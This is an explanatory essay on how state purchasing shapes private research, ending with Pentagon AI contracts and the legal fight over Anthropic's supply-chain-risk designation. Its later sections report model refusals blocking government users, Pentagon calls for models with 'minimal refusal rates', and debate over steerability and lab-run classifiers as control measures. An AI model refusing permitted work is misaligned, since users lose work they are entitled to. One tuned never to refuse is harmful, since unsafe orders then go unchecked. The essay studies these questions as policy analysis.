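Private research rose when federal purchases shifted towards high-tech products, but comparing states is a crude way to measure this. A company can win an order in Texas and do the research for it in Massachusetts. A state's research can also grow because a company moved a laboratory there, which adds nothing to the national total.

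### Firms invest to win the next contract

In 2021 NASA chose SpaceX alone to continue developing a lander for its return to the Moon. Blue Origin, a losing bidder, offered to cover up to $2 billion of the costs if NASA would keep it in the competition. A company might make such an offer because the winner of the research contract can often expect to receive the much larger orders that follow without competing for them. Belenzon and Cioaca (2025), in *Guaranteed Demand and Corporate R&D*, call this expectation guaranteed demand. Mowery thinks a similar prospect led Texas Instruments to pay for its own work on the integrated circuit.

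Belenzon and Cioaca matched $4.2 trillion of federal contracts to publicly traded American companies and found that R&D contracts led the companies to invest more in scientific research. A 2023 revision of their working paper, *Guaranteed Markets and Corporate Scientific Research*, uses a larger set of contracts and covers 4,520 firms between 1980 and 2015. It reports that when a firm received $10 million more in R&D contracts, it spent $4.7 million more of its own money on research.

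That is a reasonable bet for the firm. The average contractor received $18 million a year in R&D contracts and $93 million a year in orders for products and services. At the same rate, those R&D contracts would lead it to add about $8.5 million a year of its own R&D spending, which is cheap if it helps to win anything like $93 million of orders.

To deal with the problem of choice, Belenzon and Cioaca predicted each firm's R&D contracts from events it did not control, such as windfalls Congress gave to particular agencies. They also studied the end of the Cold War, when national priorities changed and the government moved many contracts for reasons that had little to do with technology.

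The extra $10 million also led firms to publish 3 percent more scientific papers and employ 10 percent more renowned scientists, but they did not patent more. The increase in publications was in papers that the firm's own patents did not cite and in papers that rivals' patents cited. A company has little commercial reason to pay for science that mainly helps its rivals, so the state may have been buying research the market would not have supported.

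The guarantee itself is the weak point, because R&D contracts do not mention a later order and the data do not link production contracts to the research that led to them. Belenzon and Cioaca can only infer the guarantee from where the effect is strongest. They find that R&D contracts drew in less private research as reforms in the 1980s and 1990s made agencies separate research from production and open more orders to competition. This is some evidence for the guarantee, but much else about corporate research changed in those decades.

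### Apollo's contractors grew, but the wider economy gained little

*Moonshot* (Kantor and Whalley, 2025) uses data on American manufacturing to test whether more research made places richer during the space race. NASA may have chosen contractors in places that were already growing, so the two economists looked for spending driven by the rivalry with the Soviet Union instead. According to the American Economic Association, their study of growth from 1947 to 1992 used declassified CIA documents to identify the technologies the Soviet space programme was working on. American industries with similar expertise could expect a windfall after Sputnik, however well they had been doing before.

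Research by NASA's contractors raised output, employment and investment in space-related manufacturing. Some of the workers moved in from elsewhere, but the local effects were not a misleading guide to the national effects, and both were modest. Kantor, who works at Florida State University, calls the economic results "far more targeted and mission-driven than people often assume" in a 2026 article from the university.

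A comparison between places is likely to miss benefits that reach every place at once. If Apollo's orders lowered the price of integrated circuits by giving manufacturers more experience in making them, factories far from any NASA contractor paid the same lower price as those nearby. Figures on manufacturing also leave out software companies and banks, which gained a great deal from cheaper computers. Kantor and Whalley's result therefore gives good reason to doubt that Apollo made its contractors' regions rich, but it is weak evidence against the claim that Apollo made chips cheaper.

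### Who chooses the topic?

The estimates so far measure how much firms did and give little evidence of whether the state changed what they worked on. A US Air Force programme that pays small firms for early research has provided something close to an experiment on that question. The Air Force traditionally set narrow topics, such as an electrically conductive coating to replace silver paint on advanced aircraft. In 2018 it added open topics, which let firms propose any technology they thought the Air Force might need.

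The Air Force had two reasons to try this. Some small firms relied on repeated research awards without producing anything the military used, and the large defence contractors were falling behind in innovation. In 1976 these contractors produced about 15 percent more innovation than similar firms outside defence, measured by patents and how often later patents cited them. By 2019 they produced 15 to 40 percent less, according to Microeconomic Insights' *How to get Better Innovation by Opening up R&D Procurement*.

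*Opening Up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of topic. For each topic, three officials scored every proposal, and the Air Force funded the highest-scoring ones until the money ran out. The economists used regression discontinuity, which here means comparing firms just above the funding cutoff with firms just below it. These firms are probably about equally good, so the award is the likely reason for any later difference between them. The main sample was 2,283 firms that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won one of these awards before, and it was followed until January 2023.

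| What happened to the firm later | Average for all applicants | Effect of an award on an Air Force topic | Effect of an award on an open topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Won a defence contract outside the programme | 16.6% | −8.6 points | +11.4 points |
| Raised venture funding | 9.2% | −0.6 points | +11.8 points |
| Obtained a patent | 11.2% | −8.7 points | +8.9 points |
| Won more than one further small-business award | 3.1% | +9.3 points | −0.7 points |

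The declines in the column for Air Force topics could easily be due to chance, except perhaps the decline in patents. Open awards had large effects for grants of about $50,000, a third of what the Air Force paid on its own topics. Howell and colleagues think the money matters less than the chance to show investors that a very large customer is interested.

The estimates are imprecise because there were only six open competitions, compared with 328 on topics set by the Air Force. The gap between the two kinds of award in later venture funding could be from about half a percentage point to 24 points. Adding proposals going back to 2003 narrowed the range to 5 to 16 points. In that larger sample, an award on an Air Force topic raised the chance of repeat awards by only 3 points, and almost half of all applicants won repeat awards anyway. The programme may therefore do less to keep firms reliant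 on repeat awards than the table suggests.

Open topics also attracted different firms, which were more likely to be near San Francisco, Boston or New York and about four times as likely to have raised venture funding before. To see whether these differences explained the results, Howell and colleagues looked at 507 firms that had applied for the Air Force's own topics before trying an open one. An open award still raised their chance of a later defence contract by about 15 percentage points, but the effect on venture funding fell to about 6 points, which could be due to chance. Awards on the Air Force's own topics made firms less likely to patent when the topics were narrowly written, but not when they were broader.

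These results support the view that the terms of purchase matter, because the same customer got different results by giving firms more freedom. They don't show that open terms keep a firm on a civilian course, since an open topic lets the firm choose the technology but can still draw it towards defence. Anduril, which builds military technology, won its first government contract through an open topic in 2019 and at least $756 million in further contracts by the end of 2023. Investors may have backed some of the other winners, as they did Anduril, because they expected the military to buy. Jason Rathje, one of the four economists, worked for the Air Force.

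### Police data and commercial software

A contract can also give a firm data that is more useful than money. In 2018 a police department in Heilongjiang, in north-eastern China, hired an AI company to provide a face-recognition system that could store and analyse at least 30 million face images. The company needed access to the images to do the job.

In *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (2022), Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman asked whether access like this helped Chinese face-recognition firms make products for private customers. They identified 7,837 such firms and matched them to government contracts from 2013 to 2019 and to official registrations of new software.

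Unlike most of what a firm puts into a government contract, such as engineers' time, data can be used again for other products. A firm can train an algorithm on street video to recognise the same face on several cameras, then adapt it to follow shoppers around a store. This can work even if the firm has to leave the video with the police, as long as it may keep the algorithm. Private companies also had few good substitutes for government data. Li Keqiang, then China's premier, said that government agencies controlled 80 percent of the country's data.

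To isolate the effect of data, Beraja and colleagues compared only firms that had police contracts, since a contract also brings money, prestige and useful contacts. Some firms won their first contract in an area with more surveillance cameras per person than the median, and others in an area with fewer. Before those contracts, the two groups had been increasing their output at similar rates.

Over the next three years, firms in areas with many cameras released 1.9 more commercial products than the other firms, an increase of 20 percent on their earlier level. They also released 2.9 more products for government, an increase of 52 percent. The increase in commercial products suggests that the police work did not simply take engineers away from commercial projects.

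The difference remained when Beraja and colleagues allowed for contract value, local income and the tasks involved, and when they left out Beijing and Shanghai. These checks matter because areas with many cameras might also be richer or better connected. The difference also remained for firms whose parent company already had a government contract, and which therefore gained less prestige from another. Firms with access to more data wrote more software for storing and moving data, so they may have learned to handle large datasets. But allowing for firms' earlier experience with such software hardly changed the result, which suggests that the data and the algorithms themselves account for much of the difference.

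The number of cameras is only a stand-in for the data each firm received, which nobody recorded. A more serious problem is that the neural network the economists used to sort the software by customer was right only about 72 percent of the time. If it labelled some police software as commercial, part of the growth in police software would be counted as commercial growth. Beraja and colleagues tried to prevent this by counting a product as commercial only when its description clearly indicated a private use. They got similar results when they raised the confidence threshold for the network's labels.

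The firms' output also shifted towards the state. Before their first police contract, they had released an average of 9.4 commercial products and 7.8 for government. Of the 4.8 extra products that came with more data, about 60 percent were for government. The contracts still produced a spillover to private customers.

### More research or different research?

The estimates from Moretti and colleagues and from Slavtchev and Wiederhold measure only how much research firms do. They would be the same even if all the added research went into missiles, so they can't settle the dispute over whether military money distorted computing. Kantor and Whalley measure the growth of manufacturing, which is even less directly related to that dispute. Belenzon and Cioaca mainly measure the amount of research, but they find that papers increased and patents did not, which suggests that the kind of research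 changed too.

The Air Force and Chinese studies come closer to measuring whether firms did different research. But they still mostly count who paid for a firm's work or who the product was for, and a firm can win a new customer without changing its technology much.

It is risky to apply any of these estimates to a company that earns little from the state. Suppose a company spends $1 billion a year of its own money on research and receives $1 million for research from the government. If the government raised its funding by 10 percent, or $100,000, the estimate from Moretti and colleagues would imply that the company adds at least $50 million of its own. That is absurd, so the percentage cannot hold when the state's share is so small. The estimate from Belenzon and Cioaca is more believable here, since it implies that a new $10 million R&D contract would lead the company to add $4.7 million,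 less than half a percent of its research budget. The hope of a very large order later could increase its spending more, but its existing contracts are a poor measure of that hope.

Slavtchev and Wiederhold studied whole states, so their result can't show how any one company would respond. Kantor and Whalley found modest effects even where NASA's spending was concentrated, so there is little reason to expect larger effects where NASA spent less.

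Half the firms in the Air Force study had about five employees or fewer. For a firm that size, $50,000 and an introduction to the Pentagon can decide whether it survives, but they would make little difference to a large company with plenty of investors. The finding about narrow and broad topics may also apply to large companies, since a detailed specification leaves any supplier less room for its own ideas, but nobody has tested it on them in this way.

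The Chinese result depends least on revenue. A contract that paid very little could still change a company's products if it came with data that the company couldn't get elsewhere and was free to reuse. If the data is secret, or the contract forbids the company to keep the models it trains, most of that benefit disappears, leaving only the experience of doing the work.

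## What people expect defence contracts to do to frontier labs

In June 2025 the Pentagon gave OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million to prototype AI tools. A month later it gave Anthropic, Google and xAI contracts with the same ceiling. Most people who argue about these deals rely on some view of what a state customer does to its suppliers, though few mention Minuteman or the ARPANET.

### What the Pentagon bought

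According to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office's *CDAO Announces Partnerships with Frontier AI Companies* (2025), the labs were to develop "agentic AI workflows", in which a model carries out a multi-step task with little supervision. The Pentagon funded OpenAI's contract from its research budget, so the contract was for R&D rather than a finished product.

The two parties described that deal differently. OpenAI (2025) wrote about health care for service members and their families, data on purchasing, and cyber defence. The Defense Department, which the Trump administration now calls the Department of War, announced prototypes for "both warfighting and enterprise domains".

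The $200 million ceiling is a poor guide to how much money changed hands. The Pentagon committed $1,999,998 to OpenAI at the start. At the end of March 2026, HigherGov's *HQ08832590012* still listed the total as about $2 million, and the award's potential value had risen by one dollar. Breaking Defense's *'OpenAI For Government' launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO* (2025) pointed out that even the full $200 million would have equalled only 2 percent of the $10 billion in annual recurring revenue that OpenAI claimed at the time. OpenAI would have earned the $200 million over two years.

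The terms covered much more than money. The fullest account of them is The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, published in September 2026. The news site sued the government for the documents and received more than 400 pages, many of them heavily blacked out. The Intercept has also sued OpenAI over copyright, but its article quotes many of the clauses directly.

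| Term | What it provides for | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Information for the labs | Test data for military uses, and briefings on missions, threats and plans | Police data for Chinese face-recognition firms |
| Advice from the labs | Feedback on the Pentagon's AI strategy, and forecasts of what models will do next | MIT engineers persuading the Air Force to go digital |
| Joint exercises and seminars | Simulated crises, and sessions on what models can do and what might go wrong | Bell's transistor symposium for industry and the military |
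| Refinement of models | Repeated improvement for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems | Fairchild's special production lines for Minuteman |
| Placed engineers, in OpenAI's amendment of February 2026 | OpenAI staff helping the forces to set up and use its models | Palantir's forward deployed engineers |

The first four terms appear in all four agreements. The briefings are meant "to inform development / release of technologies", so the Pentagon expected them to affect what the labs build. But the documents list what the parties may share, which is weaker evidence than a record of what they did share.

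"Refinement" could mean adjusting a separate military version or changing the model that everyone uses. In its announcement, Anthropic promised "working prototypes fine-tuned on DOD data". Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a narrower set of examples, so this sounds like a separate version. The clauses that The Intercept quotes don't settle whether a lab may reuse models trained on military data in its commercial products, as the Chinese firms did with police data.

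Under the February amendment, OpenAI's engineers can work in "warfighting support settings", including the combatant commands that run American military operations. An engineer there might notice misuse that nobody at headquarters would see, but might also come to share the command's priorities. The amendment has a section called "System Oversight", but the government blacked out all of it.

### A debt to the state

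In *The Technological Republic*, Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, and Nicholas Zamiska, its head of corporate affairs, argue that software companies should do much more defence work. They start from the claim that the market often fails to deliver what a society most needs, and say that for two decades it has steered talented engineers towards advertising, shopping and photo-sharing. They also say the companies grew rich under individual rights that took their modern form in the West, and that the United States and its allies have to defend those rights. They conclude that the engineers have an "affirmative obligation" to help with that defence, and that the need is urgent because AI could upset the balance of power between countries.

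Karp and Zamiska know that many people would rather keep business and the state apart, and they answer that "purity comes at a cost". In April 2026 Palantir posted *The Technological Republic, in brief*, a 22-point summary of their book. Fortune (2026) reported that it had drawn 32 million views. The summary's first point calls the obligation a "moral debt".

Karp and Zamiska rely on a history close to Forman's and Leslie's. All four think that military patrons once decided which problems American engineers considered important. Forman and Leslie regret that influence, while Karp and Zamiska want to restore it. Karp and Zamiska have good evidence for the scale of the military's presence, such as the years when Santa Clara County produced all of the Navy's ballistic missiles. Their account of motives is weaker. They write that the Valley's first innovators were pursuing a national project,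 but Noyce and Moore disliked government contracts. The book's example from Fairchild, spy satellite equipment, came from the parent company, not the division that made chips.

The size of a historical debt also depends on what would have happened without the state. If military orders only brought cheap chips forward by a few years, Silicon Valley owes less than if they created the industry. The part of the argument about protection doesn't depend on this history, since a company that benefits from national defence today might owe something for it even if the Air Force had never bought a transistor.

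The argument can't settle the terms on which a lab works with the military, since a lab could accept all of it and still refuse to let the military use its models for certain things. Palantir, which earns more than half its revenue from governments, would gain from a revival of national purpose in the software industry.

### Taking part in order to set limits

Anthropic and OpenAI agree that they should help defend democracies. Anthropic's chief executive writes in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) that he believes in the "existential importance" of using AI for this. He accepts that the Pentagon makes military decisions, and says Anthropic has never objected to a particular operation.

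Amodei makes two exceptions. The first is mass surveillance of Americans. The government can already buy detailed records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a picture of anyone's life. He thinks this is legal only because the law hasn't caught up with AI. The second is fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets with no human involved. He thinks they may one day be necessary, but that today's models aren't reliable enough. He says that Anthropic offered to work with the Pentagon on making them more reliable, but that the Pentagon did not accept.

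OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) has the same two limits and a third, on high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. OpenAI's case rests mostly on how it supplies the model. It runs the model in the cloud rather than on a drone or other device, uses its own classifiers (programs that check how people use the model), and keeps engineers and safety researchers with security clearances involved. If the contract failed to stop a forbidden use, one of these safeguards might. OpenAI is implicitly comparing this arrangement with one in which the Pentagon buys from a less scrupulous supplier.

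The contract is looser than the list of limits suggests. It allows "all lawful purposes" and bars the AI from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. OpenAI says the contract refers to those laws and policies as they exist today, so later changes won't weaken it. But in the passage OpenAI published, the only weapons policy with a date is a 2023 directive, cited in a sentence about testing. This may matter because President Trump ordered an update to that directive in June 2026.

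OpenAI won a concession from the Pentagon within days of their deal. After a public backlash, the two agreed to add a ban on deliberately tracking Americans, including with purchased data (Axios' *Scoop* (2026) broke the news). It is hard to say how much OpenAI's involvement with the Pentagon helped, because the Pentagon had just broken with Anthropic over the limits Anthropic set and had its own reasons to keep another supplier.

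Both labs assume that contract terms determine how a state customer affects a technology. In the early internet and in semiconductors, though, the buyer chose the terms that mattered most. ARPA let its researchers publish, and the armed services insisted on second sources. Fairchild did not tell the Air Force where it could aim Minuteman missiles, and a transistor maker had no way to enforce such a limit after delivery. A lab that runs its model in the cloud can keep checking how customers use it. This makes such limits possible, and it is also why the Pentagon finds them alarming.

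### Who decides what is lawful

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, argues that Anthropic's limits on military use are undemocratic. He told reporters that Congress passes laws, the president signs them and agencies write the regulations (Breaking Defense, *Pentagon CTO says it's 'not democratic' for Anthropic to limit military use*, 2026). In his view, a company that adds its own rules for the military is making policy without being elected to do so.

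He also has practical objections. In an interview with Pirate Wires, he said he couldn't know every exception that a department of three million people might need. He gave reporters the example of a drone swarm approaching a base faster than a human could react. He told Fortune (2026) he feared that "some guardrail picked up, some refusal happened" during a fight and left American troops at risk.

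Joel Thayer, a lawyer at the America First Policy Institute, accepts in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he argues that it can't expect to become embedded in military systems and then keep "a private veto over lawful operations". On this view, a supplier should refuse before it signs, while soldiers don't yet depend on it.

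The administration has turned these arguments into purchasing rules. In a January strategy from the Department of War (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave officials 180 days to put an any-lawful-use term into every contract for AI services. In June Trump went further in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), telling agencies to make sure that no company could disable an AI system the military depends on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy, but can grant waivers of up to a year.

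The democratic argument is strongest where Congress has passed a law. Much of what limits autonomous weapons is the Pentagon's own policy, which a defence secretary can rewrite without a vote. An article in Lawfare argues that both sides have a point, since companies may choose their customers, but that Congress should set these rules instead of leaving a defence secretary and a chief executive to settle them. That would answer Michael's complaint about unelected companies, but it would also reduce the Pentagon's freedom to decide for itself.

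Much like the Air Force in the 1960s, Michael and Hegseth think the customer should state what it needs and avoid depending on a single firm. Trump complained in his memorandum of "dangerous dependencies on single vendors". DW reported that in May 2026 the Pentagon signed agreements with seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, for its classified networks. But no equivalent of the old second-source rule requires OpenAI to show Google how it trains a model, so the Pentagon is getting alternative suppliers without spreading technical knowledge among them.

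### Lower standards and fading limits

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, used to work on safety engineering at OpenAI. She worries mainly that the military will adopt the labs' loose idea of safety. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), a paper from the institute, contrasts that idea with standards such as MIL-STD-882, which calls for eliminating hazards where possible. Under the older approach, an independent assessor checks whether a system is fit for its purpose. Khlaaf told a reporter that the military has always required such assessments of safety-critical systems. She pointed to xAI's Grok model, which had praised Hitler shortly before the Pentagon announced xAI's contract.

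The released terms partly support Khlaaf's objection. In them, the Pentagon asks the labs to forecast the risks of their own future models, and a company that sells models has an interest in which risks look large. But the labs also know things about unreleased models that outsiders don't, so the Pentagon would be foolish not to ask. The objection is strongest if the forecasts replace independent tests, which the terms don't require.

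Khlaaf also thinks the argument over red lines distracts from a more basic problem, which is that these models make things up and people are using them to help choose targets. She shares one of Michael's premises, telling The Intercept that decisions about warfare are the state's obligation and that companies shouldn't make them. But she wants public bodies to impose stricter limits, while Michael thinks the existing ones are enough.

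The Minuteman programme is an awkward precedent for her argument, because the military customer raised its suppliers' standards. She fears that a customer in a hurry will instead lower its own standards to what commercial firms consider good enough.

Other critics focus on what happens to the labs' promises. Until 2024 OpenAI banned "military and warfare" uses. In June 2025 it still told Breaking Defense that its policies prohibited developing or using weapons, but by February 2026 it had accepted use for "all lawful purposes", with exceptions. Google dropped a similar ban in 2025. Sophia Goodfriend, who studies military AI at Cambridge, argues that the agreements cast doubt on the labs' red lines, because all four companies had agreed to refine models for "autonomous systems".

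This is the view that military patrons change how their suppliers behave, and like Forman's version it doesn't require anyone to give an order. The timing complicates this view, because OpenAI dropped its outright ban more than a year before it won the Pentagon contract. The contract can't have caused that change, though the hope of one might have. Anthropic kept its two exceptions even when doing so put its contract at risk.

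Employees have sometimes resisted defence work themselves, though at Google their success was temporary. In 2018 a staff revolt led the company to leave Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google returned to defence work a few years later, so Michael cites the episode as encouragement.

### Using the state's money to buy safety

Autonetics got more reliable transistors by demanding them, and perhaps the Pentagon could get more reliable AI the same way. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, argues that a military AI system's success can depend on rules and oversight during its purchase, training and refinement, as well as its use.

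Trump's memorandum requires AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It also calls for a test range and standard testing methods, and directs agencies to prioritise research on these qualities. Labs could use much of that research in civilian models too.

The shared vocabulary hides a disagreement. Anthropic's announcement of its 2025 contract also promised "steerable" systems. The memorandum defines steerability as the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour towards given objectives, without specifying whose. A safety researcher may want a model that its developers can correct when it goes wrong, while a commander may want one that does what the commander asks. The same training could serve both, but a model that never refuses an order is safer only if the orders themselves are safe.

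The other difficulty is haste. Hegseth wants the newest models in military hands within 30 days of their public release and has made that a "primary procurement criterion". In the same document he wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". A 30-day limit avoids the delays of the Orange Book evaluations but leaves little time to find faults. A lab that wanted to please this customer would have good reason to put speed first.

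### Where they part

Much of this disagreement is about how much power the customer has over its suppliers. Karp and Zamiska evidently think it has little, since they wouldn't need to appeal to engineers' consciences if the Pentagon could buy the engineers' attention. Michael worries instead that suppliers have power over the customer. The labs think they can bargain, while Goodfriend suspects that they have already conceded.

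Sarah Kreps, a political scientist and former Air Force officer, compares AI with the integrated circuit in *The Integrated Circuit and the Future of AI Leadership* (2026). She argues that the government helped create the market for chips, then lost influence as civilian sales overtook sales to the government. With frontier AI, she says, the government arrived late, as a customer for something private firms had already developed. If she is right, the critics have less to fear from the Pentagon's purchases, but those purchases are also a weaker means of making AI safer.

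They also disagree about whether the customer influences what models are trained to do. A lab can put a limit in the contract, in its usage policy, in the classifiers around a model or in the model's training. The first two can be changed with a signature, but changing the training means producing a different model. OpenAI says it is not giving the Pentagon models without safety training.

Michael's complaints do extend to training. He wants guardrails "tuned for military applications", and in Gizmodo's *The Pentagon Claims That Anthropic's 'Soul' Creates a Supply-Chain Risk* he objects to a company's policy preferences being "baked into the model". The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that one version of OpenAI's contract called for models with "minimal refusal rates", though OpenAI and the Pentagon both say the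 final contract doesn't contain the phrase.

Such a request need not affect anyone outside the military, because a lab could train one model for the Pentagon and another for everyone else, as chip makers kept their military parts separate. If the lab trains only one model, the critics' fear and the safety buyers' hope both matter much more.

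## How much hold does a national security customer have over a frontier lab?

The Pentagon's 2025 contract with OpenAI is worth at most $200 million over two years, or $100 million a year. OpenAI's annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Fortune summarised. Even if the Pentagon spent the full amount, it would supply only about 0.2 percent of OpenAI's revenue.

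By comparison, the federal government bought 37 percent of American integrated circuits in 1968 and 10 percent in 1978. Those figures are shares of a product's sales, while OpenAI's is a share of one firm's revenue, but the gap is too wide for that difference to matter much. The government would have to pay OpenAI $5 billion a year, fifty times the ceiling, to reach even 10 percent. If firms followed revenue, as the simple model of steering assumes, this contract would hardly influence OpenAI.

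Anthropic's contract had the same ceiling, but the company stood to lose far more than the contract. Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California decided its lawsuit over the supply chain risk designation in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In that case, Anthropic estimated that losing all business with federal agencies and defence contractors would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". If that means at least $2 billion, the Pentagon was threatening revenue worth at least twenty times the most it could have paid Anthropic in a year.

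Anthropic had a reason to give the court a high estimate, but some customers did react. More than a hundred companies asked Anthropic about the designation. One partner, whose contract with Anthropic was worth millions of dollars a year, switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

The size of the contract is therefore a poor measure of the state's hold. Suppose a lab earns 0.2 percent of its profit from the Pentagon and another 10 percent from companies that also work for the Pentagon. The Pentagon makes a demand that costs nothing to meet but annoys other customers. If the Pentagon can withhold only its own orders, the lab should refuse when it expects agreeing to lose it more than about 0.2 percent of its other business. If the Pentagon can also take away the contractors' business, the lab should refuse only when it expects to lose more than about 11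 percent of the rest of its business.

### Two limits and an ultimatum

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a group of models for national security work, through Anthropic's partners. The usage policy for this work was looser than the commercial one and allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. It always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. With both limits in force, the Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months and then cleared it to support top secret projects.

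In the autumn of 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a term allowing any lawful use. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two limits. From early December to early March, Amodei and Michael traded draft wording by email. Amodei offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

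The two sides disagreed even about what Anthropic had proposed. Michael left a 4 December meeting believing that the Pentagon would have to call Anthropic for permission in real time to cross one of the limits. He later wrote that the company had demanded an approval role in military operations. Lin treated the same proposal as an offer to allow exceptions. Both descriptions could be accurate, since an exception that requires a phone call is more generous than a flat ban but no more useful to a commander under attack.

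Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. According to an account by Anthropic's head of policy, which the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to declare it essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the limits.

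Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. The next afternoon, shortly before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then went further, ordering that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defence. He signed the formal designation on 3 March.

Hegseth had relied on two statutes, and challenges under one of them go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. On 26 March Lin blocked the measures before her while she considered the case. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the separate designation before it. According to MeriTalk, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having courts manage how the military gets AI during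 a conflict. After the two rulings, agencies other than the Pentagon could use Claude, but contractors still couldn't use it on Pentagon work.

### Two courts and two laws

Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August, and the D.C. Circuit ruled against it, two to one, on 25 September. The courts applied different laws, so parts of their decisions can stand together.

| Question | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) |
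|---|---|---|
| Which law did Hegseth invoke? | A 2010 law on national security systems | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Whose conduct can create the risk? | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Must that person act with hostile intent? | Yes | No |
| Why did the Pentagon act? | Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |
| Did Anthropic get a fair chance to respond? | No | Yes |

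The 2010 law covers the risk that an adversary will sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it. Lin concluded that Congress was worried about hacking and secret tampering, and that the law therefore doesn't cover a supplier that openly insists on its terms. She pointed out that in its 2012 instructions, the Pentagon described the threat as foreign intelligence services, terrorists and other hostile elements.

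The 2018 law has a similar list but ends with "otherwise manipulate", and the three appeals judges disagreed largely over that phrase. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something, whatever the motive. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting, read the law as a defence against "nefarious actors" who use deception. She objected that on the majority's reading, a contractor able to enforce limits the Pentagon thinks unreasonable poses "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulation.

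Henderson's objection is strong. The suppliers of almost all commercial software decide what it will and won't do. The 2018 law has other safeguards, which require the head of an agency to find that exclusion is necessary for national security and that no milder measure is reasonably available. But a court that defers to the agency on both findings will stop few exclusions. CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, supported Anthropic in the case and has members who sell to the government, so it has an interest in a narrow reading of the law.

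The majority cited three facts in support of the Pentagon's decision. Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, those restrictions had more than once blocked government users' requests, and a dispute had arisen over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation abroad. The last two look less serious in Lin's account. In one incident in 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention met refusals because it was using the commercial model instead of Claude Gov, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The dispute over the operation began with an Anthropic executive's comment to a software supplier. Anthropic did nothing to stop the operation, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection.

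The fact about training is harder to dismiss. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box", and Judge Gregory Katsas worried that it might not work as the government wanted, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Nobody can tell from a model's code how it was trained. But that is true of every frontier lab's models, and government lawyers conceded before Lin that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other black box. Anthropic stood out because it had limits it wouldn't give up. If the D.C. Circuit's decision stands, a lab that trains restrictions into its models and defends them in negotiations gives the Pentagon grounds to exclude it.

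### Was it the criticism or the contract?

Both courts accepted that the First Amendment protected Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety and that the designation harmed the company. They reached opposite conclusions about whether the advocacy had caused the designation.

Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reprints the D.C. Circuit's argument, which relies on the order of events. Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI since its founding, and the Pentagon gave it a contract anyway. In January 2026 Amodei published an essay calling for limits on AI weapons. The Pentagon kept negotiating after that, and designated Anthropic a supply chain risk only when he refused the any-lawful-use term.

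Lin reached the opposite conclusion from much the same events. The two limits had been in force for two years, and no one at the Pentagon had recorded a supply chain concern until after the press began covering the dispute. The punishment came a day after Amodei's public statement. The timing can't settle the matter, because that statement was both a refusal and a criticism.

In his four-page memo justifying the designation, Michael wrote that Anthropic's risk level rose when it insisted on its terms, again when it sought an approval role, and further when it behaved "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". He therefore counted both the contract dispute and the criticism against Anthropic. Hegseth's ultimatum favours the government's explanation, since it implied that Anthropic could avoid the designation by signing, however much it had complained.

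The breadth of the punishment supports Lin's view. Losing trust in a supplier is a reason to remove its product from weapons and intelligence systems, but a poor reason to stop the Office of Personnel Management from using a chatbot, or to forbid a company that sells boots to the Army from buying Claude for its accountants. The D.C. Circuit judged only the exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain, while Lin judged the whole campaign. The contract dispute could explain the exclusion and still leave much of the campaign unexplained.

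Thayer, who filed a brief supporting the government, agrees with Lin that invoking national security can't by itself end judicial review. But he thinks she gave too little weight to the uncertainty a commander faces when a supplier reserves control over lawful uses. That uncertainty does matter to the military, and it would justify buying from another supplier, which Lin's ruling expressly allows.

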